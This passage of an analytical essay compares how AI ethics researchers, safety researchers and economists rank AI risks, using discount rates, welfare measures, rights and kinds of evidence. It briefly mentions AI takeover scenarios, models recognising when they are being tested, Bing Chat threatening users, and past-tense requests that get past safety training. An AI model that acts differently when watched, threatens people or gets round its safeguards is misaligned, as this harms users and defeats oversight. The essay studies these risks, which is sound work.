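r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

Only δ makes a harm count for less merely because it comes later. The growth term, μg, assumes that people will be richer and that an extra pound will matter less to them. L allows for risks such as a catastrophe that wipes out a project's benefits. A high risk of catastrophe raises L, which makes future benefits count for less, including the benefit of preventing later catastrophes.

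Since R consists of deaths, the UK's 1.5% discount rate for health may be more suitable. That rate leaves out the growth term, on the argument that rising wealth is no reason to care less about health. Freeman and Groom would instead use 3% for most projects and increase the money value of health over time, which has much the same effect as a lower rate. They recommend 1.5% for protection against disasters such as pandemics, because such protection helps most when society is worst off. WDEZ reports that the Treasury has announced it will cut the main rate to 3%.

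The probability matters much more than any of these choices. With the ten-year delay and the 30-year horizon, R outranks F once its yearly probability exceeds 0.03% without discounting, or 0.046% at 7%, the highest official rate. Discounting at that rate therefore raises the threshold by about half, whereas the estimates that Carlier, Clarke and Schuett collected from safety and governance researchers differed by a factor of a thousand. In this example, the ranking depends on the cut-off date and the probability, and ordinary discount rates hardly affect it.

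That would change if the delay were much longer. If R were impossible until year 101 and both harms counted forever, a constant rate of 1.6% would be enough to put F first. Freeman and Groom's two recommended rates, 3% and 1.5%, would then give opposite rankings if they stayed constant. HM Treasury guidance avoids part of this problem with its own cut-off, which has limited such calculations to 125 years since 2018.

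Some evidence also suggests that disciplines agree on the discount rate. The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports a survey in which 91% of philosophers and 77% of economists were comfortable with 2%. However, only 29 philosophers took part, and almost half of them didn't answer that question. They were specialists in discounting, so ethics researchers who study AI might answer differently.

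### Arguments for giving catastrophes extra weight

The expected loss may understate a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. Suppose a government could hand its payment system over to AI. There is a 90% chance that this gains $100 billion and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw costs $800 billion. Handing it over now is worth $10 billion in expectation:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10

A year's trial would reveal the flaw but give up $5 billion of the gain, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 95 = $85.5 billion. If the government could undo a bad decision after a year at a cost of $5 billion, handing the system over now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 5 = $89.5 billion, and waiting would be a mistake. The chance of a flaw is the same in both cases, but it is better to learn first when the decision is irreversible. Economists call this a real options approach, and Freeman and Groom think it handles extinction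 better than standard discounting does.

The argument works only if people learn something by waiting. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if a delayed medical system would have saved lives. Harms smaller than a catastrophe can also be irreversible. If software wrongly flags a family for neglect and the authorities remove a child for three years, the family cannot get those years back.

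*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) gave a second reason for extra weight. When people don't know how a system works, they have to average over several possibilities, and the alarming ones can dominate the average. Suppose the chance of disaster is one in a billion under one model of AI and one in a hundred under another. Someone who is 99% sure of the first model should still put the overall chance at about one in 10,000. This uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes remain fairly likely.

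Whether a fat tail dominates the expected loss depends on how fast the probability falls as the damage grows. Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected ten deaths a year. If a disaster ten times as large is always a hundredth as likely, the larger ones add little, and the total is about 11 expected deaths a year. If it is always a fifth as likely, each tenfold increase in size doubles the expected deaths. Counting disasters of up to a billion deaths, the total is then 1,270 a year, and about half of that comes from the largest disaster, which has a yearly chance of less than one in a million. Weitzman concluded that the economic consequences of fat-tailed uncertainty can easily outweigh the effects of discounting.

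In the most extreme version of Weitzman's result, which also requires strong aversion to risk, the expected loss has no upper limit. Deaths among people alive today can't exceed about eight billion, but an estimate of expected deaths is still unreliable because it depends mostly on the probability of the worst case. Ignorance can also support the opposite policy. A worldwide system for monitoring AI research might have its own small chance of a terrible outcome, such as a government using it to stay in power permanently, and a fair comparison would have to include that risk too.

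### Arguments for giving catastrophes less weight

Many people suspect that expected loss gives rare catastrophes too much weight. If nobody can tell whether R has a yearly probability of 0.001% or 0.1%, the calculation looks precise but can't show which harm should come first. A defender of expected loss can reply that leaving R off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability below 0.02%, which is also a guess. But anyone can invent any number of disasters and demand the same treatment for each, so experts need some way to decide which ones to take seriously. Fields differ on what evidence should decide this.

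Even if everyone knew the probabilities, they could still disagree about how much weight to give very small ones. Philosophers call a view "fanatical" if it implies that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain. Someone who maximizes expected value would let a thousand people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving enough future lives. Most people find this absurd, and some would ignore very small probabilities.

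*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. One difficulty with rejecting fanaticism is that a series of reasonable choices leads to the fanatical one. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a 98% chance of saving 100,000 seems better still. After 1,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 0.004%. People who reject the final gamble have to refuse one of the steps, even though each looks like a good trade.

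Ignoring small probabilities also makes a ranking depend on how someone divides up the risk. Suppose a government ignores any risk with a chance below one in a million. It would ignore a disaster with a yearly chance of one in two million, but over a decade the same disaster has a chance of about one in 200,000, so the government would have to consider it.

The objection is strongest against arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future people. Shulman and Thornley think one such argument goes too far, since it implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for a small reduction in existential risk. The objection is much weaker against R, at 0.1% a year, or against the median researcher's 5% in the AI Impacts survey, because governments routinely spend money on less likely dangers. Critics who think 5% is far too high are disputing the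 probability rather than objecting to fanaticism.

### Are ethics researchers near-term and safety researchers long-term?

The common claim that ethics researchers care about the present and safety researchers about the far future conflates when a harm begins, how long it lasts and whether future people are the reason to prevent it. The claim does have some historical basis. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that prominent early voices on existential risk, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, often held views such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

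Many safety researchers expect the danger soon. A 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, has AI systems take over by around 2030. Most of the few safety researchers in Field's survey also disagreed that AGI is too far away to worry about. In the invented example, someone who thinks R becomes possible in year 3 would rank it first even over a five-year horizon, by $30 billion to $10 billion. That ranking doesn't depend on concern for future generations, and neither does Jones's case for spending on AI safety.

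Social harms can also last for generations. If biased software refuses a family a mortgage, their children may grow up in a poorer district with worse schools, and the grandchildren may inherit nothing. Discounting reduces the weight of these later losses, as it does for a distant catastrophe. At a discount rate of 3%, a $100,000 loss to a grandchild in 60 years counts as about $17,000 today. An ethics researcher who wants to count the whole effect of the refusal therefore has reason to favor a low discount rate and a long horizon.

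The harms that different experts study probably still differ in timing on average, since those studied by ethics researchers have often already happened, while loss of control to a superintelligent system has not. But the timing of the harms an expert studies is weak evidence of that expert's values. Two people who care equally about their grandchildren may work on different risks because one expects dangerous AI in 2029 and the other expects it in 2090 or never.

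### When frequent harms add up to a catastrophe

The example of F and R assumes that the two harms are independent. Kasirzadeh questions that assumption by distinguishing two kinds of existential risk. A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. On the accumulative view, surveillance, disinformation and job loss are harms in themselves and can also cause an existential catastrophe.

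Suppose that, in this example, each year of F also raises R's yearly probability by 0.001 percentage points, because a society that keeps suffering F copes less well with shocks. That adds $100 million to R's expected loss in every year from 11 to 30, or $2 billion in total. A year of F at the start then costs $4 billion instead of $2 billion. Preventing F would also make R less likely, and a list that ranked the two separately would undervalue preventing F. But nobody has measured such a link for AI, and one a hundred times weaker would hardly matter.

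Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and governments fail to coordinate as regional conflicts grow into wars.

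The scenario is less gradual than Kasirzadeh's theory, which holds that even a modest shock could bring down a weakened society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster in any society. She also considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which is necessary for an existential catastrophe.

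*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs neither a trigger nor an AI system that seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they depend on human work. A café serves the coffee people want because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their labor. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

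If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't. When a skill seems likely to be automated, people have less reason to spend years learning it, which speeds up the replacement. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less, so it has less reason to give them a say. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public attitudes that might have protected human jobs.

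People could stay fairly rich during part of this process. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which growth is high and redistribution may support everyone, but people have less and less influence on what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in extinction, even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

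The argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. Even with rapid AI progress, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected workers to receive 45% of output in 2050, so firms and governments would still depend on them. The argument also assumes that resistance fails. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories describe harms that reinforce each other but neglect the conflict and political opposition that could slow or reverse those harms.

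That criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would weaken because people would be losing economic and political power at the same time. But neither paper shows that the reinforcing forces would outweigh the forces opposing them. Strikes and elections still work, and workers who expect to lose their influence have a reason to use them while they can.

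Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. This disruption could come years before the technology people feared, or even if it never arrives.

Gradual loss of control is also hard to place on a list of risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats it as a separate category, but in the pathway the paper describes, AI displaces workers until they can no longer afford to live. A panel that ranked "job loss" and "gradual loss of control" as separate risks would be ranking the beginning and the end of the same process.

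## What counts as harm: rights, distribution and total welfare

Experts may also rank risks differently because they define harm differently. On a total-welfare view, the size of a harm is everyone's losses minus everyone's gains, regardless of who loses. A distributive view gives more weight to the losses of people who are badly off. A rights-based view holds that some acts, such as refusing a woman a job because of her race, are impermissible no matter how much other people gain.

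An invented example shows how this choice changes a ranking. In harm X, an AI pricing system costs a million people $100 each, and each of them has an income of $50,000 a year. In harm Y, a faulty benefits system costs 10,000 people $5,000 each, and each of them has an income of $10,000 a year. The total loss is $100 million in X and $50 million in Y, so X is twice as bad when harm is measured in money.

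But the victims of Y lose half their income, while the victims of X lose 0.2% of theirs. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that losing a tenth of one's income hurts equally at any income. (The British discount rate relies on the same assumption when it sets μ to 1.) The losses of welfare are then:

X: 1,000,000 × ln(50,000 / 49,900) ≈ 2,002

Y: 10,000 × ln(10,000 / 5,000) ≈ 6,931

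Y is now about 3.5 times as bad. This is still a total-welfare ranking, because it counts every unit of welfare equally. Y comes first only because a dollar adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's.

Prioritarianism, a distributive view, gives extra weight to the welfare of the badly off, not just to their dollars. Suppose a person on $50,000 and a person on $10,000 each lose a tenth of their income. On the logarithmic assumption, they lose the same amount of welfare, so a total-welfare view treats the two losses as equally bad. A prioritarian thinks the poorer person's loss is worse because that person was already worse off.

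One way to put numbers on this is to set welfare at zero for an income of $1,000 and take the square root of each person's welfare before adding up:

X: 1,000,000 × (√3.9120 − √3.9100) ≈ 506

Y: 10,000 × (√2.3026 − √1.6094) ≈ 2,488

Y is now 4.9 times as bad. Here the extra weight only widens the gap, but it can also reverse a ranking, as it does if X costs each person $400:

| Measure | X at $100 each | X at $400 each | Y |
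|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $100 million | $400 million | $50 million |
| Total welfare (logarithmic) | 2,002 | 8,032 | 6,931 |
| Prioritarian | 506 | 2,032 | 2,488 |

At $400 each, X is worse in total welfare, but Y is worse by the standards of a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the badly off. How much extra weight to give them is a moral choice that data can't settle. The zero point also matters, since setting zero welfare at $100 a year instead of $1,000 lowers the ratio in the first case from 4.9 to 4.2.

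Now suppose Y happened because the benefits system unlawfully discriminated against one ethnic group. A rights-based view ranks Y above X without adding up the losses, even if X cost each person $4,000. But if the pricing system in X had illegally used people's medical records, both harms would violate rights, and people who hold this view would need another way to compare them.

Rights also work better as limits on what someone may do than as a guide to what to prevent. A government must not run a discriminatory benefits system, but that doesn't mean it should spend its next dollar fighting discrimination by others instead of preventing deaths. And many defenders of rights accept that a large enough disaster can justify overriding a right.

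### Sociotechnical harms

Ethics researchers often describe harm in distributive terms. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately shows Black women |
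| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources from marginalized groups | Hiring software favors men's résumés |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition makes 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people or takes away their privacy or control | A man keeps access to his ex-girlfriend's car through its app |
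| Societal | Systems damage institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Bots spread propaganda to sway votes |

If the two groups in the speech recognition example spoke equally often, a system that made 27 errors per 100 words for everyone would make just as many errors overall, but there would be no quality-of-service harm because neither group would get worse service than the other. Representational harms are even harder to add up. Someone measuring total welfare can count the distress that a degrading search result causes, whereas Shelby and colleagues treat the reinforcement of an unjust hierarchy as a harm in itself.

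This view also differs from prioritarianism, because it compares social groups rather than individuals. If dictation software keeps misunderstanding a wealthy Black surgeon, she suffers a quality-of-service harm. A prioritarian would give her loss little extra weight, since she is better off than most people.

Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. They want developers to anticipate such experiences, so the definition doesn't exclude future harm. But it fits the harm of being refused a loan better than the harm of human extinction, because nobody would be left to experience anything afterwards.

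Shelby and colleagues don't rank the five types of harm by importance, and they found more than one type in about 80% of the works they reviewed. The first two types are prominent partly because the search terms included "representational harm" and "allocative harm".

### Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, turns some rights-based judgments into rules. It bans certain uses of AI outright, such as scoring people on their social behavior and then treating them unjustifiably badly because of the score. A city that ran such a system couldn't defend it by showing that residents gained more than the low scorers lost.

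Most of the Act is less absolute. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which is close to expected loss. It allows hiring software, which can also violate rights, if companies meet certain requirements. Even some of the bans have exceptions. Police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but a country can let them use it to find a kidnapping victim or prevent a terrorist attack. Someone who thinks such surveillance is wrong whatever its benefits would reject those exceptions.

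### Extinction and people who don't exist yet

The total-welfare view has its most striking implications when it counts people who may live in the future. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that the probability of extinction gets more weight than, say, building a hospital. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, gives a weaker definition, on which the long-term future is one of the most important considerations in ethics, so someone who accepts only this version may still choose to build the hospital.

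Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and a policy cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the policy saves 8,000 people alive today and makes a million future lives possible, so more than 99% of the lives at stake belong to people who don't exist yet. If those lives count, extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed 99% of people and let the rest rebuild, although the number of deaths would be almost the same. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this comparison famous.

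The argument assumes that it is bad for a possible person never to exist. Many philosophers deny this because nobody loses anything, and they would count only the 8,000. Distributive views have trouble with the question because someone who never exists is neither badly off nor well off. On most rights-based views, failing to create a person doesn't violate anyone's rights.

Brennan defends concern for the future by pointing to climate change, which mostly harms people who aren't born yet. Few people think this makes pollution acceptable. But the comparison supports only part of the longtermist argument. Climate change will harm people who will exist, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. A person can want to protect her great-grandchildren from floods without thinking she has a duty to ensure that they exist.

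### Gebru and Torres's critique

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they consider closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four mostly concern enhanced humans, space settlement and superhuman intelligence. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

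*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents the thesis of her paper with Torres. They argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from a moral framework rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the AGI movement still contains the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, adds that they object to building a system with "undefined" applications. It is hard to say which tests a system should pass if its purpose hasn't been stated.

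Torres has also attacked longtermism's conception of harm, in a passage that Brennan quotes. Torres argues that if the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be that trillions of people were never born, then it seems right to neglect or even harm people alive today to make sure those trillions exist. The objection is partly about distribution, because the losses of a poor community today look negligible in a total that includes trillions of future lives. It is also about rights, because it seems that those future lives could outweigh any right.

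Brennan replies that TESCREAL isn't a single ideology. The label does reveal assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, but Gebru and Torres apply it both to Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying AI causes deaths. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to enhance humans or settle space. Brennan adds that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divided their money between present and future people, which they wouldn't be expected to do if they always put the far future first.

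*Response to Torres the case against longtermism*, a forum post, argues that philosophers have reformulated longtermism so that it no longer depends on total utilitarianism. For instance, someone could oppose extinction because people today owe it to earlier generations to pass on what they inherited.

The history of an idea doesn't show whether it is true, so the link to eugenics can't refute longtermism. Gebru and Torres also claim that the prejudices persist and affect the systems people build, and testing that claim requires evidence about those people and systems. This part of the critique applies more to companies trying to build AGI than to safety researchers who want to stop them. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky largely agree on this, despite their opposed philosophies.

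Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. People who believe AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, and those who don't may worry more about climate change. Brennan's view is right when the probability is high. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, which would put it near the top of almost any list of risks. But at one chance in a billion, the expected loss is eight people alive today, or about 1,000 if the total includes a trillion future lives. The ranking may then depend on whether we count people who would never be born.

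### Why fields and conceptions match only loosely

The texts give some support for associating ethics researchers with rights and distribution, and economists and safety researchers with total welfare. But safety researchers can also argue from rights. Extinction would violate the right to life of eight billion people, and a company that risks it imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it.

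Bias also lowers total welfare. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert defended a high severity rating for discrimination by citing lost lives and economic damage of more than $2 billion a year. Another described a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, which makes them less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. The extra deaths count as harm on a total-welfare view, and they count for more on a distributive view if the patients were already badly off. On a rights-based view, the unequal treatment is a harm. An ethics researcher could study the formula for any of these reasons.

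### One scale for every harm

To compare 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues needed a scale that covered all these conceptions at once. Theirs has ten kinds of harm, four of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations |
| 2 | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference |
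| 3 | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression or apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to human existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

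On this scale, X falls on the line between levels 3 and 4, while Y is at level 3. Counting Y as discrimination probably wouldn't raise it above level 3. Y therefore never ranks first on the scale, although it does under logarithmic welfare, prioritarianism and a rights-based view. The scale includes discrimination and rights, but it counts financial losses in dollars, regardless of how poor the victims were.

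The scale's exchange rate between deaths and money varies. It is $1 million per casualty at the bottom of level 3, $10,000 per death at the top of level 4 and $100,000 per death at the threshold of level 5, all well below the $10 million that US agencies use. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime becomes almost impossible to remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert making that comparison would have to decide how many years without political freedom are as bad as a death.

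The top level has no ceiling, so a disaster that kills two million people gets the same score as human extinction. For a longtermist, this hides the most important difference on the list. Averaging the scores can also hide large differences in expected deaths. Suppose risk A is certain to kill 10,000 people (level 4), while risk B has an even chance of killing two million (level 5) or doing almost nothing (level 1). A's average score is 4 and B's is 3, yet B has 100 times as many expected deaths.

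MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page of the study's results, sorts risks by how often experts chose "catastrophic", but users can sort by average severity instead. Competitive dynamics, the risk that rivals in an AI race release unsafe systems, ties for first by average severity but ranks below at least three other risks in the default order.

Some experts raised questions that the levels leave open. One pointed out that some companies would gain from systems that work unequally well, and asked whether those gains should cancel out the losses. They should on a total-welfare view, but not on a rights-based one. The same expert asked what to compare the kidney formula with. A more accurate blood test would save lives, but if the patients' insurance didn't pay for it, the realistic alternative to a biased formula might be no better.

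A scale must also specify who can be harmed. None of the ten categories directly covers animals or AI systems. Saeri and colleagues told experts to rate the risk of mistreating AI systems by adapting the human rights category, which many found difficult. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

The strictest rights-based view is incompatible with a scale of this kind, because once a wrong is given a number, a large enough financial loss can rank above it. For example, apartheid-like conditions in one country rank at level 4, below a financial loss of $100 billion, or about $12.50 for each person on Earth.

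## What counts as evidence of a risk

Experts who agree on what harm is can still disagree about whether a risk is real, because their fields accept different kinds of evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites platform data suggesting that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental-health crisis such as psychosis or mania. An ethics researcher might want to hear from those people and their families. An economist would ask how many of them would have been in crisis without the chatbot. A security specialist might check whether someone could use a chatbot to cause such a crisis in a chosen victim, and a safety researcher might test how the model responds to a user who describes delusions.

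| Evidence | Field that relies on it most | What it can reveal | What it must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented cases, audits and testimony | Ethics research | Harms that have happened, and how | Harms that haven't happened yet |
| Causal estimates from data | Economics | How much of a change AI caused | Effects too new or too rare to appear in data |
| Working demonstration of an attack | Security | That an attack is possible | Whether anyone will carry it out, and harms without an attacker |
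| Laboratory tests of model behavior | Safety research | What existing models do in chosen conditions | Behavior that appears only outside the tests |
| Theoretical argument | Safety research | Risks from systems nobody has built | Errors in its own assumptions |

A documented case shows that a harm can happen, but not how often it does. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal uses of AI such as scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but data on how common they are remain limited. An audit gives more information than a single case because it checks a system's results across many people. One audit found that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care.

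Causal estimates need a comparison group and enough time for an effect to appear. Some studies of companion chatbots link heavy use to more loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so a correlation alone doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness. Better data may resolve this question, but there will never be data of this kind on human extinction.

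For a security specialist, one successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, even if nobody knows how often it would. Researchers have, for example, bypassed models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a system is secure, because a real attacker may be more skilled or more patient.

Laboratory tests can find dangerous behavior before anyone gets hurt, but models may behave differently in ordinary use. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but still scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the "evaluation gap" and report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested.

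Only theory can tell us about systems that don't exist yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a history of how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and how that prediction prompted people to look for it. But those scientists could rely on established chemistry, and there is no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

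In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) counts theory and simulation as rigorous evidence if the methods are transparent, replicable and sound. An argument about superintelligence can be transparent, but it is hard to say what replicating it would mean. Bommasani adds that public health has a formal system called GRADE for grading evidence. The International AI Safety Report doesn't require its sources to be peer-reviewed and relies on its authors' judgment instead.

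### Proof and reasons to act

Whether a risk is proven and whether to act on it are separate questions. Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a share e of a loss L. If p is the probability of the loss when nobody acts, the measure pays when:

p × e × L > C, so p > C / (eL)

For a safety rule that costs $1 billion and would halve a loss of $100 billion, the threshold is:

1 / (0.5 × 100) = 2%

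A researcher who is 90% sure that the loss won't happen can call the risk unproven and still support the rule, because doing nothing has a higher expected cost. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 billion. The rule costs $1 billion and leaves an expected loss of $5 billion, for a total of $6 billion.

A government could instead wait until someone demonstrates harm. If the whole loss comes at once, this amounts to never acting, because by then there is nothing left to avert. But waiting can be right when harm builds up slowly. Suppose the $100 billion would come as $5 billion a year for 20 years, and the first year would show whether the harm is real. If it is real, waiting that year costs $2.5 billion, the half of the first year's loss that the rule would have averted. If it isn't, waiting saves the $1 billion cost of the rule. Acting at once is better only when:

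2.5p > 1 − p, so p > 29%

The threshold for acting immediately has risen from 2% to 29%, although the total loss is the same. Economists mostly study gradual changes, so they have more reason to wait for data than safety researchers who fear a sudden, irreversible loss. An ethics researcher could object that waiting allows people to be harmed in the first year.

### Can probabilities of extinction guide policy?

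Both calculations need a value for p. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody has a usable value for extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

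Where other evidence is lacking, experts rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

How much this matters depends on the cost of the policy. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people are a loss of $80,000 trillion. A measure that removes 1% of the risk and costs $1 billion is worth its cost if the risk is above about one in 800,000, and both medians are. If the same measure costs $16 trillion, the risk must be above 2%, and only one median is. The objection is therefore strongest against very expensive measures, such as stopping AI development.

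Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the first result too, because when the loss is this large, even a tiny probability can justify heavy spending. They compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager. The 1% reduction is also a guess. They add that a government has to explain its reasons to the people whose freedom it restricts, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. This is a serious objection to banning the release of open models, but a much weaker one to funding research.

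They also doubt that a good track record shows whom to trust. In their example, one forecaster knows every true probability, and another is just as good except that it never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. This exaggerates the difficulty, because hardly any of the questions in the example concern rare events. Far fewer forecasts would be enough if all of them did. If the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 events whose true probability is one in a million, it would expect about ten to happen, and almost certainly none would. The harder problem is that skill at predicting dam failures may not carry over to AI.

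Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the existential risk from AI is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. A commenter on the essay replied that uncertainty applies to their position too, and asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reason to demand more evidence for restrictions, but it doesn't support their claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

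*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a forum post by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, but if a forecast of extinction came true, no one would be alive to check it.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes faster than evidence about its effects accumulates. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Governments also have a third option, because some measures are cheap and produce evidence.

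Casper and colleagues center their argument on such measures. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules such as incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. A reporting rule that cost $10 million and averted 5% of the $100 billion loss would be worth its cost if the probability of that loss were above 0.2%.

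They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Companies have a legal reason to keep quiet, because a written record of a danger can help someone sue them. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Even if each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

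Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. A demand for evidence can be reasonable even if some people who make it benefit from delay. Bias can also exaggerate risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it does among safety researchers. They consider that community an echo chamber where giving a high probability of doom seems to have become a way to show commitment. Reporting rules help only if a disaster gives some warning and someone reads the reports.

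Still, these rules appeal to people who disagree about the risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes what AI researchers agree on, asks policymakers to establish reporting that generates evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor could probably support such reporting too, because incident reports are useful even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

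### When documented harms count as anecdotes

Ethics researchers complain that other people discount documented harms as anecdotes. Researchers have measured some of these harms, including unequal referrals by a health algorithm and unequal error rates in speech recognition. Yet Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, as saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination".

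A single case can also be stronger evidence than it seems. If benefits software rejects a woman's claim because her records show two addresses, it will probably reject other people with two addresses for the same reason. A security specialist accepts one working jailbreak as proof of a flaw, so an ethics researcher can fairly ask why one wrongly rejected claim counts for less. However, other people can repeat the jailbreak, while they may be unable to find out why the software rejected her claim. Her case also doesn't show how many other people this has happened to.

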